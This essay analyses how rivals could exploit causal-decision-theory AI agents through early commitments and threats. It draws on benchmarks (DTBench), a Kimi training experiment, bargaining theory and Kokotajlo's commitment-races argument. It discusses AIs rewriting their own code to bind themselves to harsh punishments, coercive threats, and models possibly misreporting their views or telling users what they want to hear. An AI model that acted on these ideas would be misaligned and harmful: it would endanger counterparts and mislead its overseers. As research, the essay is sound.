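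DeepSeek's working suggests that it reasoned evidentially when it made this switch, though a rival might take the switch for a sign of causal reasoning. It assumed a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time and calculated about $991 for one box and $1,010 for both. In doing so, it treated its own choice as evidence of the prediction, as an evidential reasoner would. Grok did the same calculation but took one box. The survey used only a few prompts, and the blogger warned that their wording might have influenced the answers.

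DTBench tests models more systematically. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, it has 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them written by Oesterheld. Of these, 130 are about attitudes and 407 test whether a model understands such problems, for example by asking what a given theory recommends. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gets 98 per cent of the understanding questions right, where guessing would get 40 per cent. This score does not show whether the model reasons causally itself, because a model can work out what a causal reasoner would do without being one.

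So far, more capable models have tended to favour causal decision theory less. The researchers in the Kimi experiment asked Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to name the correct theory, and each chose functional decision theory in all 100 samples. Under this theory, an agent chooses as if it were determining the output of its decision procedure everywhere, including in copies of the agent and in other people's predictions of it. *Cheating Death in Damascus* applies the theory to the Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin, where the agent cooperates because its twin runs the same procedure.

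Functional decision theory also recommends refusing blackmail. In Schwarz's example of Stormy and Donald, Donald should not pay under this theory, because Stormy would not have threatened someone she expected to refuse. If Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol acted on the theory they endorse, a rival that chose them because it expected them to give way would get 20 units instead of 50.

DTBench can't show whether a model would do this, because its attitude questions compare causal theory only with evidential theory. For a visible commitment, the important property is updatelessness, which means sticking to the plan that would have looked best before the agent learned what the rival had done. Functional decision theory and an updateless version of evidential theory have this property, but ordinary evidential theory doesn't. One of DTBench's developers wrote in the discussion of the Kimi experiment that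 the team would like to add updatelessness but that it isn't currently a priority.

Cooper, who checked the benchmark's questions, found 17 on which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with evidential theory, leaving aside some questions that also measure other things. She thinks evidential theory, its updateless version and functional theory all give the same answer on 13 of them. Ordinary evidential theory differs from the other two on only 2. An overall score on this benchmark is therefore very weak evidence of how a model would respond to a commitment it has already seen.

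A further problem is that a model might give the causal answer without reasoning causally. In one question that Cooper left aside, an AI assistant checking a program notices that the program will produce an agent that behaves more like a causal reasoner, and the model has to decide whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 answered no every time. The benchmark counts this as the causal answer, but a model might also answer no because the programmer seems unlikely to care.

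### Do stated views predict conduct under threat?

A causal AI would have good reason to endorse functional decision theory if rivals were listening. The endorsement has no downside for the AI, and if it lowers the rival's confidence below 55 per cent, it leaves the AI 25 units better off. There is no evidence that Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol answers strategically like this. A commenter on the Kimi experiment offered the simpler explanation that models tell users what they think the users want to hear. People who bring up functional decision theory usually favor it.

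Test scenarios have a similar weakness, because a model that recognises a well-known puzzle may give the expected answer and then behave differently in an ordinary negotiation over computing capacity. Near the start of its training, Kimi reasoned in one answer that puzzles about identical copies are often designed to elicit cooperation, and then cooperated.

The Kimi experiment is some evidence that conduct and stated views are connected, since training that changed how the model played also changed its opinions. But the researchers didn't test whether the trained model gives in to threats more often. The result also doesn't show the reverse, that a rival could infer a model's conduct from its opinions.

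It also makes the newest models' answers harder to explain. If reinforcement learning rewards causal behaviour, and causal behaviour makes models endorse causal theory, the most capable models should endorse it, but they reject it. One commenter suggested that either developers' training doesn't reward causal behaviour or models are learning to misreport their views. A developer of DTBench favoured a version of the first explanation, that AI companies aren't yet doing much of the relevant training in which several AIs interact. If so, today's answers may be a poor guide to models trained differently next year.

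Better evidence would come from negotiations that don't look like philosophy puzzles. Researchers have begun to run simulated crises, but to identify an AI's reasoning they would also need to vary why the rival committed. In some trials, the rival would bind itself to demanding 75 units because it had accurately predicted that the AI would accept. In others, it would have been bound to the same demand before it knew anything about the AI. The AI would know which case it was in and would care only about the units at stake in that deal.

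| | Rival committed because it predicted acceptance | Rival would have committed against anyone |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal AI** | Accepts 25 | Accepts 25 |
| **Evidential AI** | Accepts 25 | Accepts 25 |
| **Functional AI** | Refuses | Accepts 25 |
| **AI that always refuses unequal splits** | Refuses | Refuses |

If models that endorse functional decision theory refused in the first column and accepted in the second, their stated views would be a good guide to their conduct. If they accepted in both, a rival could ignore those views. The experimenters would have to repeat the trials with different wording and real consequences. They would also have to keep the model's stated opinion out of the conversation, so that the model didn't choose an answer just to be consistent with it.

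The trials would also have to be one-off deals. Even a causal AI may refuse for the sake of its reputation if it expects to bargain again. Refusing is worth the 5 units it costs now if it has more than a 20 per cent chance of preventing a similar demand later, because each demand prevented saves the AI 25. (Whether a known habit of refusing really deters rivals is a separate question.)

### When knowledge goes out of date

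Even if a rival correctly identifies a causal AI, the AI may have changed by the time they bargain. *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, an older blog post, claims that any sufficiently powerful AI built to use the theory would soon modify itself to stop using it. A causal AI has a reason to change if it expects future rivals to examine it before deciding whether to commit, because becoming an AI that refuses to give in would cause those rivals not to commit.

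This correction would be incomplete, though. A commenter on *Can you control the past* explains that a causal AI that redesigns itself would still ignore correlations that existed before the change. It would take one box if the predictor had studied it after the redesign, but both boxes if the predictor had studied it earlier, because the redesign couldn't affect a prediction already made.

Suppose an AI redesigns itself in June. A rival that examines it in July finds that it refuses unequal demands, and doesn't commit. But another rival copied the AI in May and has already committed because of how the copy behaved. The redesign can't change what the second rival learned, so the AI has no causal reason to plan to refuse that rival's demand. An old copy of a causal AI could therefore remain valuable to a rival after the AI has corrected how it deals with everyone else.

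Developers might make the correction instead, for commercial reasons. Companies want copies of their own AI to work together, and training them to cooperate might push them away from causal reasoning more generally. One commenter on the Kimi experiment expected this to happen. Another replied that commercial incentives would lead developers to change an AI only as far as a causal AI would change itself, which would leave the same gap. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* reports a related concern from Redwood Research's DTBench team that AI companies may train their systems towards causal decision theory without noticing. In that case, a rival that ran its own tests could know more about an AI's disposition than its developer does.

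## How much the first committer can take

The 75 units in the standard example were only an illustration. A rival that can demand any amount would choose the most that a causal AI will still accept, which depends mainly on what the AI gets without a deal.

### The ceiling

The AI accepts a final demand if it would be left with more than its conflict payoff. If V is the total to divide and d_A is the AI's conflict payoff, the rival can demand anything below

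V − d_A

In the standard example this ceiling is 100 − 20 = 80. At exactly 80 the AI would be indifferent between accepting and refusing, so the rival has to demand slightly less. A demand for 79 leaves the AI 21, which is more than the 20 it would get by refusing.

The rival would have got part of this without committing. If d_R is the rival's conflict payoff, an agreement produces a surplus over conflict of

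S = V − d_A − d_R

which is 60 here. If the default division splits the surplus equally, each side gets its conflict payoff plus 30. By committing, the rival can take at most the AI's half of the surplus, so the largest transfer is S/2, or 30 units.

Committing is worth most to a rival that would do badly in ordinary bargaining. A rival that would get two thirds of the surplus without committing ends up with 60 units, and committing can add at most 20 more.

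A cautious rival would also stay some way below the ceiling. If it demands 79, the AI loses only 1 unit by refusing. If the rival thinks the AI's conflict payoff is 20 but it is really 22, the AI refuses and the rival gets 20 instead of the 50 it could have had.

### Making conflict worse for the AI

A rival can raise the ceiling by making conflict worse for the AI. Suppose a firm can cut off some of the AI's computing power if talks fail, which would lower the AI's conflict payoff from 20 to 5. The ceiling rises to 95 and the surplus is 75, so an equal split gives the firm 20 + 37.5 = 57.5 units without any commitment. By committing to a demand first, the firm can take up to 37.5 more.

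Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his earlier theory of bargaining to cover threats like this one. As Fanning and Wolitzky (2020), in *Reputational Bargaining*, describe the model, each player first chooses a threat, meaning what it will do if talks fail. The two threats together determine the conflict payoffs. The players then divide the total according to Nash's bargaining solution, which is the division with the highest product of the two sides' gains over conflict. When a unit is worth the same to both sides, this means splitting the surplus equally, so the rival gets

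(V + d_R − d_A) / 2

The rival therefore wants a threat that makes d_R − d_A as large as possible, and the AI wants one that makes it as small as possible. In Nash's model, the rival gains nothing from a threat that would harm both sides equally.

For a lone committer, such a threat can still be valuable, because the rival's own conflict payoff doesn't affect the ceiling.

| | AI's conflict payoff | Rival's conflict payoff | Rival's default share | Ceiling | Largest transfer |
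|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard example** | 20 | 20 | 50 | 80 | 30 |
| **Threat hurts only the AI** | 5 | 20 | 57.5 | 95 | 37.5 |
| **Threat hurts both equally** | 5 | 5 | 50 | 95 | 45 |
| **Threat hurts only the rival** | 20 | 5 | 42.5 | 80 | 37.5 |

In the last row, the AI is the one making the threat, which raises its default share by 7.5 units but leaves the ceiling at 80. So the power to hurt a rival helps a causal AI in ordinary bargaining, but not against a rival that has already committed.

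A threat that would hurt both sides does great harm if the rival making it has misjudged the AI. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni imagines two AIs negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands an 80 per cent share and will set off a doomsday device if the other refuses. A causal AI would give in, but the other AI is bound to demand half no matter what, so the device goes off.

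Nash assumed that players must carry out their threats. But a firm might not want to cut off a paying customer once talks have failed, and the AI can take this into account. If it thinks there is an even chance that the firm will carry out the threat, it expects 12.5 from conflict, and the ceiling falls from 95 to 87.5. Abreu and Pearce (2015) argue in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the players deal with each other indefinitely and can sign contracts.

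### Commitments that may not hold

The AI may also doubt the demand itself. For a demand of 75, the AI has to be about 83 per cent sure of the commitment, as found earlier, and the same comparison shows how much a rival can demand at other levels of confidence. If the AI gives the commitment a probability c of holding and expects the default 50 otherwise, refusing is worth 50 − 30c, so it accepts demands up to

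50 + 30c

| Chance that the commitment holds | Largest demand the AI accepts | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80 | 30 |
| 90% | 77 | 27 |
| 75% | 72.5 | 22.5 |
| 50% | 65 | 15 |
| 25% | 57.5 | 7.5 |

A rival whose commitment has a 50% chance of holding still gets half of the largest possible transfer. The rival only has to ask for less, and because the AI accepts, nobody finds out whether the commitment would have held.

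The rival has to guess c. Suppose its commitment is firm, but it knows only that the AI's estimate lies between 50 and 100 per cent, with every value equally likely. Its best demand is then 65, which the AI would accept even if its estimate were 50 per cent. Each unit above 65 raises the chance of refusal by 1 in 15, and a refusal leaves the rival at least 45 units worse off.

### When backing down has a price

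Many real commitments are partial. A negotiator can back down, but loses more the further they do so. *Commitment Tactics*, a book chapter on such commitments, discusses Schelling's example of the union officials. In *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, Muthoo (1996) studied a game in which both sides make partial commitments at the same time, and the outcome depends partly on Nash's bargaining solution. Under certain assumptions about the losses from backing down, he found a single equilibrium, in which a player's share is larger the more it would lose for each further unit it gave up.

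To see why, suppose that in the standard example the AI can't bind itself, while the rival pays a penalty of 1 for every unit by which it falls short of its announced demand. If the rival announces 60, its gain over conflict is 40 and the AI's is 20. Conceding a unit would cost the rival 2, including the penalty, and give the AI 1. Each amount is 5 per cent of that side's gain, so the concession wouldn't raise the product of the gains, and under Nash's solution the rival keeps its 60. If the rival had announced 70, conceding a unit would cost it 4 per cent of its gain and raise the AI's by 10 per cent, so under Nash's solution it would have to lower its demand and pay the penalty.

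For a penalty of k per unit, the same reasoning lets the rival secure

20 + 60(1 + k)/(2 + k)

A rival that commits first can take 50 with no penalty, 60 with a penalty of 1 and 75 with a penalty of 10. With a penalty of 10, the rival would accept 71 rather than fight, but it still gets its full 75 if the two sides divide the surplus by Nash's bargaining solution. If the AI could instead make a single final offer, it would offer just over 70 and keep almost 30.

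The outcome can be much worse if both sides try to commit and neither knows whether the other will be able to back down. The economist Vincent Crawford studied this problem in 1982, in a model where each side's cost of backing down is private information. According to Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, Crawford showed that the bargainers may fail to agree, and that this risk is unavoidable if high costs are unlikely. Weak commitments are dangerous because they tempt each side to try its luck. Suppose that in the standard example each attempt to commit to 75 holds half the time, and a side whose attempt fails is free to adapt. If the rival makes an attempt, the AI averages 42.5 if it also tries and 37.5 if it doesn't. The rival faces the same choice, so both try, and a quarter of the time both commitments hold and each side gets 20.

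Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen took this further in 2008. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* reports their finding that clashing demands may be unavoidable if the parties can attempt commitments only before the talks and the attempts sometimes fail. If commitments never fail but cost a little to make, one side may take the whole surplus, an 80–20 split here, because the other side won't pay for a commitment it expects to be useless. Ellingsen and Miettinen's later paper, *Tough negotiations* (2014), models commitments that wear off at random and that negotiators can replace with new ones. In that model, the faster commitments wear off, the more equal the final terms are.

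### Bargaining with someone who might be obstinate

All these calculations treat the AI's refusal as final or nearly so. In many negotiations, though, a refusal only leads to another round of offers, and a rival may then need hardly any real commitment to take a large share from a causal AI.

The game theorist Roger Myerson showed this in a 1991 textbook. In his model, two players take turns making offers, with no fixed end, and both lose from delay. Both know that one player is flexible, meaning it will accept less whenever that leaves it better off. The other is probably flexible too, but there is a small chance it is obstinate, meaning it always demands a certain share, say 75 per cent, and never accepts less. A flexible player can pretend to be obstinate by making the same demand.

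Myerson found that the player who might be obstinate gets close to 75 per cent, and almost at once. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, point out that this doesn't depend on how likely obstinacy is, as long as the chance is above zero, or on which player is more impatient. What it does need is for offers to come so often that neither side loses much by waiting one more round. (The smaller the chance of obstinacy, the more frequent the offers may have to be.)

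Fanning and Wolitzky explain that the flexible player, here the AI, would refuse 25 only if it expected the rival to soften soon. Each time the rival doesn't soften, the AI must think the rival more likely to be obstinate. Eventually it is sure enough to accept, so there is a latest time by which it gives in.

The second step shows that this time must come very early. Shortly before it, a pretending rival has no reason to accept less, because it can get 75 by waiting a little longer. But then the AI gains nothing by waiting either, so it should give in sooner. The same reasoning applies to that earlier time, and the delay shrinks towards zero as offers become more frequent.

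In Myerson's game, a 1 per cent chance of obstinacy gets the rival nearly 75, but under the formula 50 + 30c, a commitment with a 1 per cent chance of holding lets the rival demand only 50.3. The formula assumes that if the AI refuses and the rival isn't really bound, the two sides split evenly. In repeated bargaining, a rival that isn't bound can keep pretending, and will want to if it knows the AI will soon give in, so the AI can no longer fall back on an even split.

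### Why certainty about the AI matters

Abreu and Gul extended the analysis to cases where either side might be obstinate. Each side then keeps up its demand and hopes that the other will give in first. The longer a player holds out, the more convinced its opponent becomes that it is obstinate. In equilibrium, both players must become certain of the other's obstinacy at the same moment, so a player that would take longer to convince its opponent must give in at the start with some probability. If it doesn't give in then, its opponent thinks it more likely to be obstinate, which closes the gap.

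Suppose the AI and the rival both demand 75 of the 100 units and are equally patient, and the rival has a 10 per cent chance of being obstinate. In this model, endless disagreement gives each side nothing, so the conflict payoffs of 20 don't apply. If the AI is less likely to be obstinate than the rival, the probability that it gives in at the start is 1 minus the AI's chance of being obstinate divided by the rival's.

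| Chance that the AI is obstinate | Chance that the AI gives in at once | Average payoff of a pretending rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 75 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 74.5 |
| 1% | 90% | 70 |
| 5% | 50% | 50 |
| 10% | 0% | 25 |

In the last row, neither side has an advantage. Both hold out so long that half of the total is lost to delay, and on average each gets only what it would have got by giving in at the start.

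The first row applies to an AI that everyone knows to be causal. There is no chance that it is obstinate, so the rival learns nothing from the AI's refusals, and the AI can never build a reputation however long it holds out. If there were even a 0.1 per cent chance that the AI was obstinate, the rival would take each refusal as a sign that the chance may be higher.

The rival's advantage comes from the difference between the two sides' chances of being obstinate. If both chances are small and similar, the AI can do well by demanding less than the rival. Suppose each side's chance is 0.1 per cent, the rival demands 75 and the AI demands 50. The AI loses less by waiting than the rival does, because it is passing up an offer of 25 and the rival is passing up 50. For each side to be willing to wait, the AI must give in twice as fast as the rival. The faster a player is expected to give in, the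 more obstinate it looks if it hasn't, so the AI's reputation for obstinacy grows twice as fast. The rival therefore gives in at the start about 97 per cent of the time.

Abreu and Gul proved a general version of this. If both chances shrink towards zero in proportion and each side can imitate a wide range of demands, they agree almost immediately and divide the total according to their patience. With equal patience, each gets half. But if only the AI's chance shrinks to zero, the rival gets the largest demand it can imitate. A rival's tests of an AI are never perfect, so the AI's chance is unlikely to reach zero, but in the table a chance of zero gives nearly the same result as a hundredth of the rival's chance.

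These results rely on obstinate players never giving in. Fanning and Wolitzky describe work by Wolitzky on players who announce a tough plan, follow it for a long time and then concede to any demand. If such players are more common than truly obstinate ones, waiting out a tough opponent makes sense. An AI that thought its rival's owners would probably lose patience after a month would therefore have a reason to hold out.

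The results also rely on each side correctly predicting how the other will play. Wolitzky dropped this assumption and calculated how much a player can guarantee itself by announcing a demand, given a known probability z that it is bound to that demand. Against a flexible opponent that may hold any reasonable beliefs about what the player will do, the player can guarantee itself 1/(1 − ln z) of the total. If z is 1 per cent, this is only about 18 units out of 100. To get close to 75, the rival needs an AI that expects it to keep pretending to be bound.

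Experiments with people partly support the theory. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2014), in *Bargaining and reputation*, had subjects bargain with either another person or a computer that never changed its demand, without telling them which. Fanning and Wolitzky report that subjects copied the computer's demand more often than a control group that faced only people. But many still asked for an even split, and agreements took longer than predicted. In another experiment they cite, one subject made all the offers in a negotiation with no time limit, and most pairs agreed almost immediately on an even split. When the proposer could make only one offer, the splits were relatively unequal. These results fit Myerson's argument if proposers thought some people would insist on a fair share, since a responder can then hold out for one.

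### What limits the take

An AI with a fallback is harder to exploit. If the fallback is worth 30 units, for example, the most the first committer can take falls to 70. This limit holds even if the first committer can make conflict much worse for the AI, as long as the AI can leave before the punishment starts.

An outside option can limit how much the first committer takes, and in repeated bargaining it can also remove the benefit of pretending to be obstinate, as Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel showed in 2002. In their model, each side's outside option is worse than an ordinary deal but better than what an obstinate opponent would leave it. An AI that could get 30 units elsewhere would walk out if it believed its rival would never offer more than 25. A flexible rival doesn't want to lose the deal, so it drops the pretence and they settle on ordinary terms.

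Fanning and Wolitzky think this matters most when players can imitate only a few fairly aggressive demands. A rival that could credibly insist on 69 would leave the AI 31, enough to keep it bargaining. In an experiment they describe, adding outside options made subjects less likely to imitate aggressive demands, but they walked out too often for bargaining to become more efficient.

The rival may be able to walk away too. In *'Take it or Leave it' Offers*, negotiators can build a reputation for being ready to walk away for good unless they get what they ask for. Bargaining power shifts towards the player who can set such a deadline. A rival with this option has less need to wait for the AI to give in.

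The rival can also safely demand less if it doesn't know the AI's conflict payoff. Suppose the payoff is usually 20 but sometimes 40. Only an AI with the lower payoff would accept a demand just under 80, but either type would accept one just under 60. If the chance of the higher payoff is more than 1 in 3, the rival does better by demanding about 60. An AI whose payoff is really 20 then keeps about 40 units, twice what it would have kept if the rival had known its payoff.

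An AI with the higher payoff gets less protection. A rival that thinks the AI is unlikely to have this payoff demands nearly 80, the AI refuses, and both lose the surplus. Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* names private information as one of two broad reasons why bargaining ends in war even though fighting is wasteful.

*Outside Options, Reputations, and the Partial Success of the Coase Conjecture* (2026) shows a similar limit in a model of a buyer and a seller who may each be committed to a fixed price. Only the buyer knows how much it values the good and what it could get elsewhere. If many values and fixed prices are possible and commitment is very unlikely, the seller's price stays below the lowest outside option or half the lowest value, whichever is larger. A buyer who values the good highly therefore benefits from the seller not knowing this.

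Finally, earlier committers may already have taken most of what the AI would give up. Suppose two rivals both make demands on the AI's default share of 50, and the whole deal fails unless the AI meets both. Their demands must total less than 30, because the AI would otherwise prefer its conflict payoff of 20. If the first rival takes 25, less than 5 is left for the second. If the second doesn't know about the first and also asks for 25, the AI refuses and everyone loses the deal.

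*Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* finds that when every party has to agree, there is always an equilibrium in which the bargainers waste some of the total. They can avoid waste only if commitments are likely enough to bind and there are few enough bargainers. A latecomer that can worsen the AI's conflict payoff is less constrained by what others have taken. If the AI has 25 units left, a latecomer that lowers that payoff from 20 to 5 could take almost 20 of them.

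## How the advantage of committing first becomes a race

A rival facing a single causal AI that can't commit has no need to hurry. In the standard example, the rival gains 25 units and the AI loses 25, whether the rival binds itself a year or a minute before the AI acts. A race can start only if someone else could also commit. This could be another rival after the same units, the AI itself if it can bind itself visibly, or an owner who signs a contract forbidding the AI to accept less than 75 units.

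Waiting to learn more becomes risky once someone else might commit first. Suppose the AI's conflict payoff is equally likely to be 20 or 40, and a month of study would reveal which. A rival with no competitors waits, then demands just under 80 if the payoff is 20 or just under 60 if it is 40, and averages about 70. A rival that expects a competitor to commit within the month has to choose now. It does best by demanding just under 60, about 10 less than the lone rival's average, because a demand near 80 would fail half the time and average only about 50.

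### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that this pressure could push even very capable AI systems into committing too early, sometimes with disastrous results. The argument concerns what he calls consequentialists, agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. A causal AI fits this description, and so does an evidential one. The argument has six steps:

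1. Consequentialists give in to credible threats, unless giving in would do too much damage to their reputation.
2. They also make threats whenever they expect the victim to give in and not retaliate.
3. So when two of them meet, the one that commits first can largely control what the other does.
4. Each can work this out, so each wants to commit before it learns of the other's commitments.
5. The earlier they commit, the less they know about the world and about each other.
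6. If they commit in ignorance of each other, their commitments may be incompatible, and neither can back down.

Kokotajlo compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a pot or let it grow. Both would do better if they let it grow for a while, but each wants to take the larger share just before the other does. Similarly, consequentialists would all benefit from learning more before they commit, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the rest.

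He presents this as a risk, describes his claims as vaguely stated and weakly held, and doesn't think disastrous commitments are the default outcome. He accepts that reputation protects people in most ordinary situations. For example, even a consequentialist won't hand over lunch money to a schoolyard bully if doing so invites more bullying. But reputation may not be enough when the stakes are very high or when the parties don't expect to meet again.

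Kokotajlo gives several reasons to doubt that AI systems will avoid threats and costly fights just because these are fairly rare in human society. An AI could bind itself to carrying out a devastating punishment by changing its own code, whereas people can rarely make a lifelong commitment on a whim. Its commitments would be easier to believe, and some AIs would be hard to retaliate against. An AI might also not care about its reputation if it doubted that other powerful agents existed who would exploit a show of weakness. And people do threaten and fight each other, especially where no government can stop them.

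### First in order of learning

Kokotajlo pictures agents that gradually learn about one another, each on its own timeline, while also making choices. A consequentialist adapts to whatever commitments it knows about when it chooses. In this argument, a commitment therefore comes first if the other side learns about it before binding itself, regardless of clock time.

Suppose that on Monday a rival binds itself to demand 75, and on Tuesday the AI, unaware of this, does the same. The rival committed first, but neither commitment influenced the other, and both sides get 20.

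Now suppose the rival is a program that will start running on Friday. Its code shows that it will commit to demanding 75 without checking what anyone else has done. A causal AI that reads this code on Monday can't change what the rival will do on Friday. It therefore leaves itself free to accept 25, although it had four days to commit first.

Knowledge can be a disadvantage in such a race. In the second case, the AI gave way because it understood its rival, which won by paying no attention. An AI can also learn about a commitment without observing it. If it thinks hard about what its rival is likely to do, it may conclude that the rival will insist on 75, and will then want to give way. An AI that foresees this has a reason to commit before thinking much about the rival.

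Kokotajlo expects the pressure to be worst in acausal bargaining, where parties that may never communicate respond to predictions or simulations of one another. Many others could observe an AI's reasoning and act on what they find. Bluffing would be impossible, and the AI would be under constant pressure to commit before thinking further.

### Two AIs that punish bullying

A race can end badly even if nobody in it is greedy. In Kokotajlo's main example, two AIs think about commitment races and then change their own code so that they will resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying differently. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When they meet years later and discover the difference, their commitments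 lock them into all-out war.

The two solutions agree in the standard example because the two sides are in identical positions. But suppose one side, B, has only enough electricity to use 50 of the 100 units of computing capacity, while the other, A, can use all 100. The conflict payoffs are still 20 each.

- Under Nash's solution, the two sides split the surplus of 60 equally, so each ends up with 50.
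- Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the most that A could gain over conflict is 60 and the most that B could gain is 30. A therefore gains twice as much as B, which leaves A with 60 units and B with 40.

If A follows the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution and B follows the Nash solution, A asks for 60 in good faith and B treats the request as bullying. B then asks for 50, which A also treats as bullying. A few minutes of discussion beforehand might have settled the disagreement, but each had already bound itself to punish the other. The damage also depends on how harsh the punishments are. If each AI had bound itself only to refuse unfair deals, they would have avoided a war and received 20 units each.

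### When both sides commit unseen

How often would two sides clash in the standard example if both could commit and neither could see the other's choice? Let p be the probability that the other side commits to 75. Then:

- committing is worth 20p + 75(1 − p)
- waiting is worth 25p + 50(1 − p)

Committing is better when p is below 5/6, waiting is better when p is above it, and the two are equal at exactly 5/6. As in Chicken, there are two equilibria in which only one side commits, but sides in identical positions have no obvious way to decide which of them it will be. In the only equilibrium in which both use the same strategy, each commits with probability 5/6.

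| Outcome | Probability | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| **Both commit** | 69% | 20 each |
| **Only one commits** | 28% | 75 and 25 |
| **Neither commits** | 3% | 50 each |

Each side expects about 29 units, compared with 50 if neither had been able to commit. Both are worse off because each had a chance to gain 25 by committing first.

The result is this bad partly because conflict is fairly mild. A side that commits stands to gain 25 if the other waits, and to lose only 5 if the other commits as well. In general, each side commits with probability

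gain / (gain + loss)

The table shows what happens when conflict is worse, with everything else unchanged.

| Conflict payoff | Chance that each side commits | Chance of conflict | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 83% | 69% | 29.2 |
| 10 | 63% | 39% | 34.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 37.5 |
| −100 | 17% | 3% | 45.8 |

Both sides do better on average when conflict is more destructive, because fear of it keeps them from committing. This is somewhat reassuring about commitments that could start a war, but it assumes each side correctly judges how likely the other is to commit. If the conflict payoff is −100 and each side wrongly thinks the other has a 10 per cent chance of committing, both will commit and get −100.

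### Several rivals after one transfer

Rivals can also race each other when the AI can't commit at all. Suppose three firms each want to take the 25 units from a causal AI, and the losers find out in time to give up. They won't clash, but they will spend resources on being first, for instance by hiring engineers to speed up their commitments or paying for priority on a blockchain.

Economists often describe such races with a model named after Gordon Tullock, in which each competitor's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If a firm spends x and the others together spend X, its expected profit is

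25x / (x + X) − x

A firm gains from spending another unit as long as 25X / (x + X)² is greater than 1, where x is its own spending and X is its rivals' combined spending. With three identical firms, X = 2x, so each spends 50/9, or about 5.6 units. Together they spend about 17 units competing for a prize of 25.

| Number of rivals | Spending by each | Total spending | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
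| 1 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 12.5 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 5.6 | 16.7 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 22.5 | 0.3 |

The AI loses 25 regardless of the number of rivals, but less of that loss becomes profit for anyone as the number of rivals grows. Small profits also limit how many firms will join. If preparing to commit cost 2 units, a fourth firm would stay out because it would expect to earn only 1.6 before that cost.

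In Tullock's model, a firm that spends less than the others still has some chance of winning. If the biggest spender always won, the firms together would spend the whole 25 on average. A race to commit may be closer to the second case, because being second by a millisecond is as bad as being second by a day.

### Choosing when to move

Hamilton and Slutsky (1988), in *Endogenous Timing in Duopoly Games*, studied a similar race between two firms that can choose when to set their output. Each firm can fix its output in the first of two periods, without knowing whether the other is doing the same, or wait and respond to what it sees. In the duopoly described earlier, a lone leader produces 60 units. If both firms commit to 60, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything. The table gives the profit of the firm choosing the row.

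| | Other firm commits to 60 | Other firm waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Commit to 60** | 0 | 1,800 |
| **Wait** | 900 | 1,600 |

Hamilton and Slutsky concluded that one firm will lead and the other will follow, but their theory doesn't predict which firm leads. They set aside another equilibrium, in which both firms commit to 40, because waiting is never worse than committing to 40 and is sometimes better. If the firms are identical and can only wait or commit to 60, then in the equilibrium where both use the same strategy, each commits with a probability of about 18 per cent. That is far below the 83 per cent in the standard example because a firm that commits here risks losing 900 to gain 200.

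Differences between the two sides may determine who leads. In *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership*, van Damme and Hurkens (1996) write that Schelling saw that everyone would try to commit and that fear of a clash might hold some of them back, but that he didn't work out the result. Van Damme and Hurkens worked it out for two firms with different costs. They assumed that players who are unsure which equilibrium to expect will settle on the less risky one, and found that the firm with lower costs leads.

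For example, suppose one firm in the duopoly has no costs and the other pays 12 for each unit. The lower-cost firm does better by committing to its best output as a leader if it thinks the other is less than 21 per cent likely to commit. For the higher-cost firm, the limit is 15 per cent. The lower-cost firm can therefore tolerate more risk, and if both know this, both may expect it to go first. Similarly, if the rival's conflict payoff in the standard example were 24 instead of 20, the rival would lose only 1 unit in a clash, so it should commit unless it was more than 96 per cent sure that the AI would commit too. The AI's limit would still be 83 per cent. A clear difference like this could prevent a race, but only if both sides agree on who has the advantage.

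Uncertainty about the world also gives firms a reason to wait. Van Damme and Hurkens describe models in which demand is unknown until the second period, and there is an equilibrium in which both firms move early if uncertainty is low and late if it is high. Kokotajlo likewise grants that AIs will balance the advantage of committing early against the value of learning more. How hard they race therefore depends partly on how much they still have to learn.

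People seem to race less than the theory predicts. *To commit or not to commit* reports an experiment on Hamilton and Slutsky's game. Outcomes with one leader and one follower were extremely rare. Subjects often produced the output levels of simultaneous choice, and sometimes colluded. In *Endogenous timing in duopoly*, Fonseca, Müller and Normann (2005) tested a version in which firms first announce when they will produce and then produce in that order. In theory, announcing the first period is always better. With the profits above, a firm that does so earns 1,600 instead of 900 if the other firm also goes early, and 1,800 instead of 1,600 if the other goes late. A substantial proportion of subjects still chose the second period.

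We can learn little from either experiment about AI systems that calculate more strictly than people do. But the version with announcements suggests a way to make a race less harmful. When both firms rush to go first in that game, they learn that they will be choosing at the same time, and each produces 40. The rush does no damage because the firms have committed only to when they will act, not yet to how much they will produce.

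### Would capable agents see the trap?

Kokotajlo argues that an AI can see that hasty commitments lead to disaster and still have an incentive to make them. He is answering the objection that any AI capable enough to be dangerous would see this danger. He says an AI that weighs the danger against the incentive will still commit sooner than would be best for everyone, and perhaps while it is less wise than it will later become. He uses himself as an example. When he first learned of updatelessness, a way of making decisions that resembles a standing commitment, he resolved to follow it from then on. He is now glad that he couldn't bind himself to it.

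Greater capability may also help less with bargaining than with other problems. An AI that improves will beat a fixed Go program more easily, but not an equally improved copy of itself. As AIs become more capable, they will find better ways both to cooperate and to gain an advantage over each other, and it is an open question which will grow faster.

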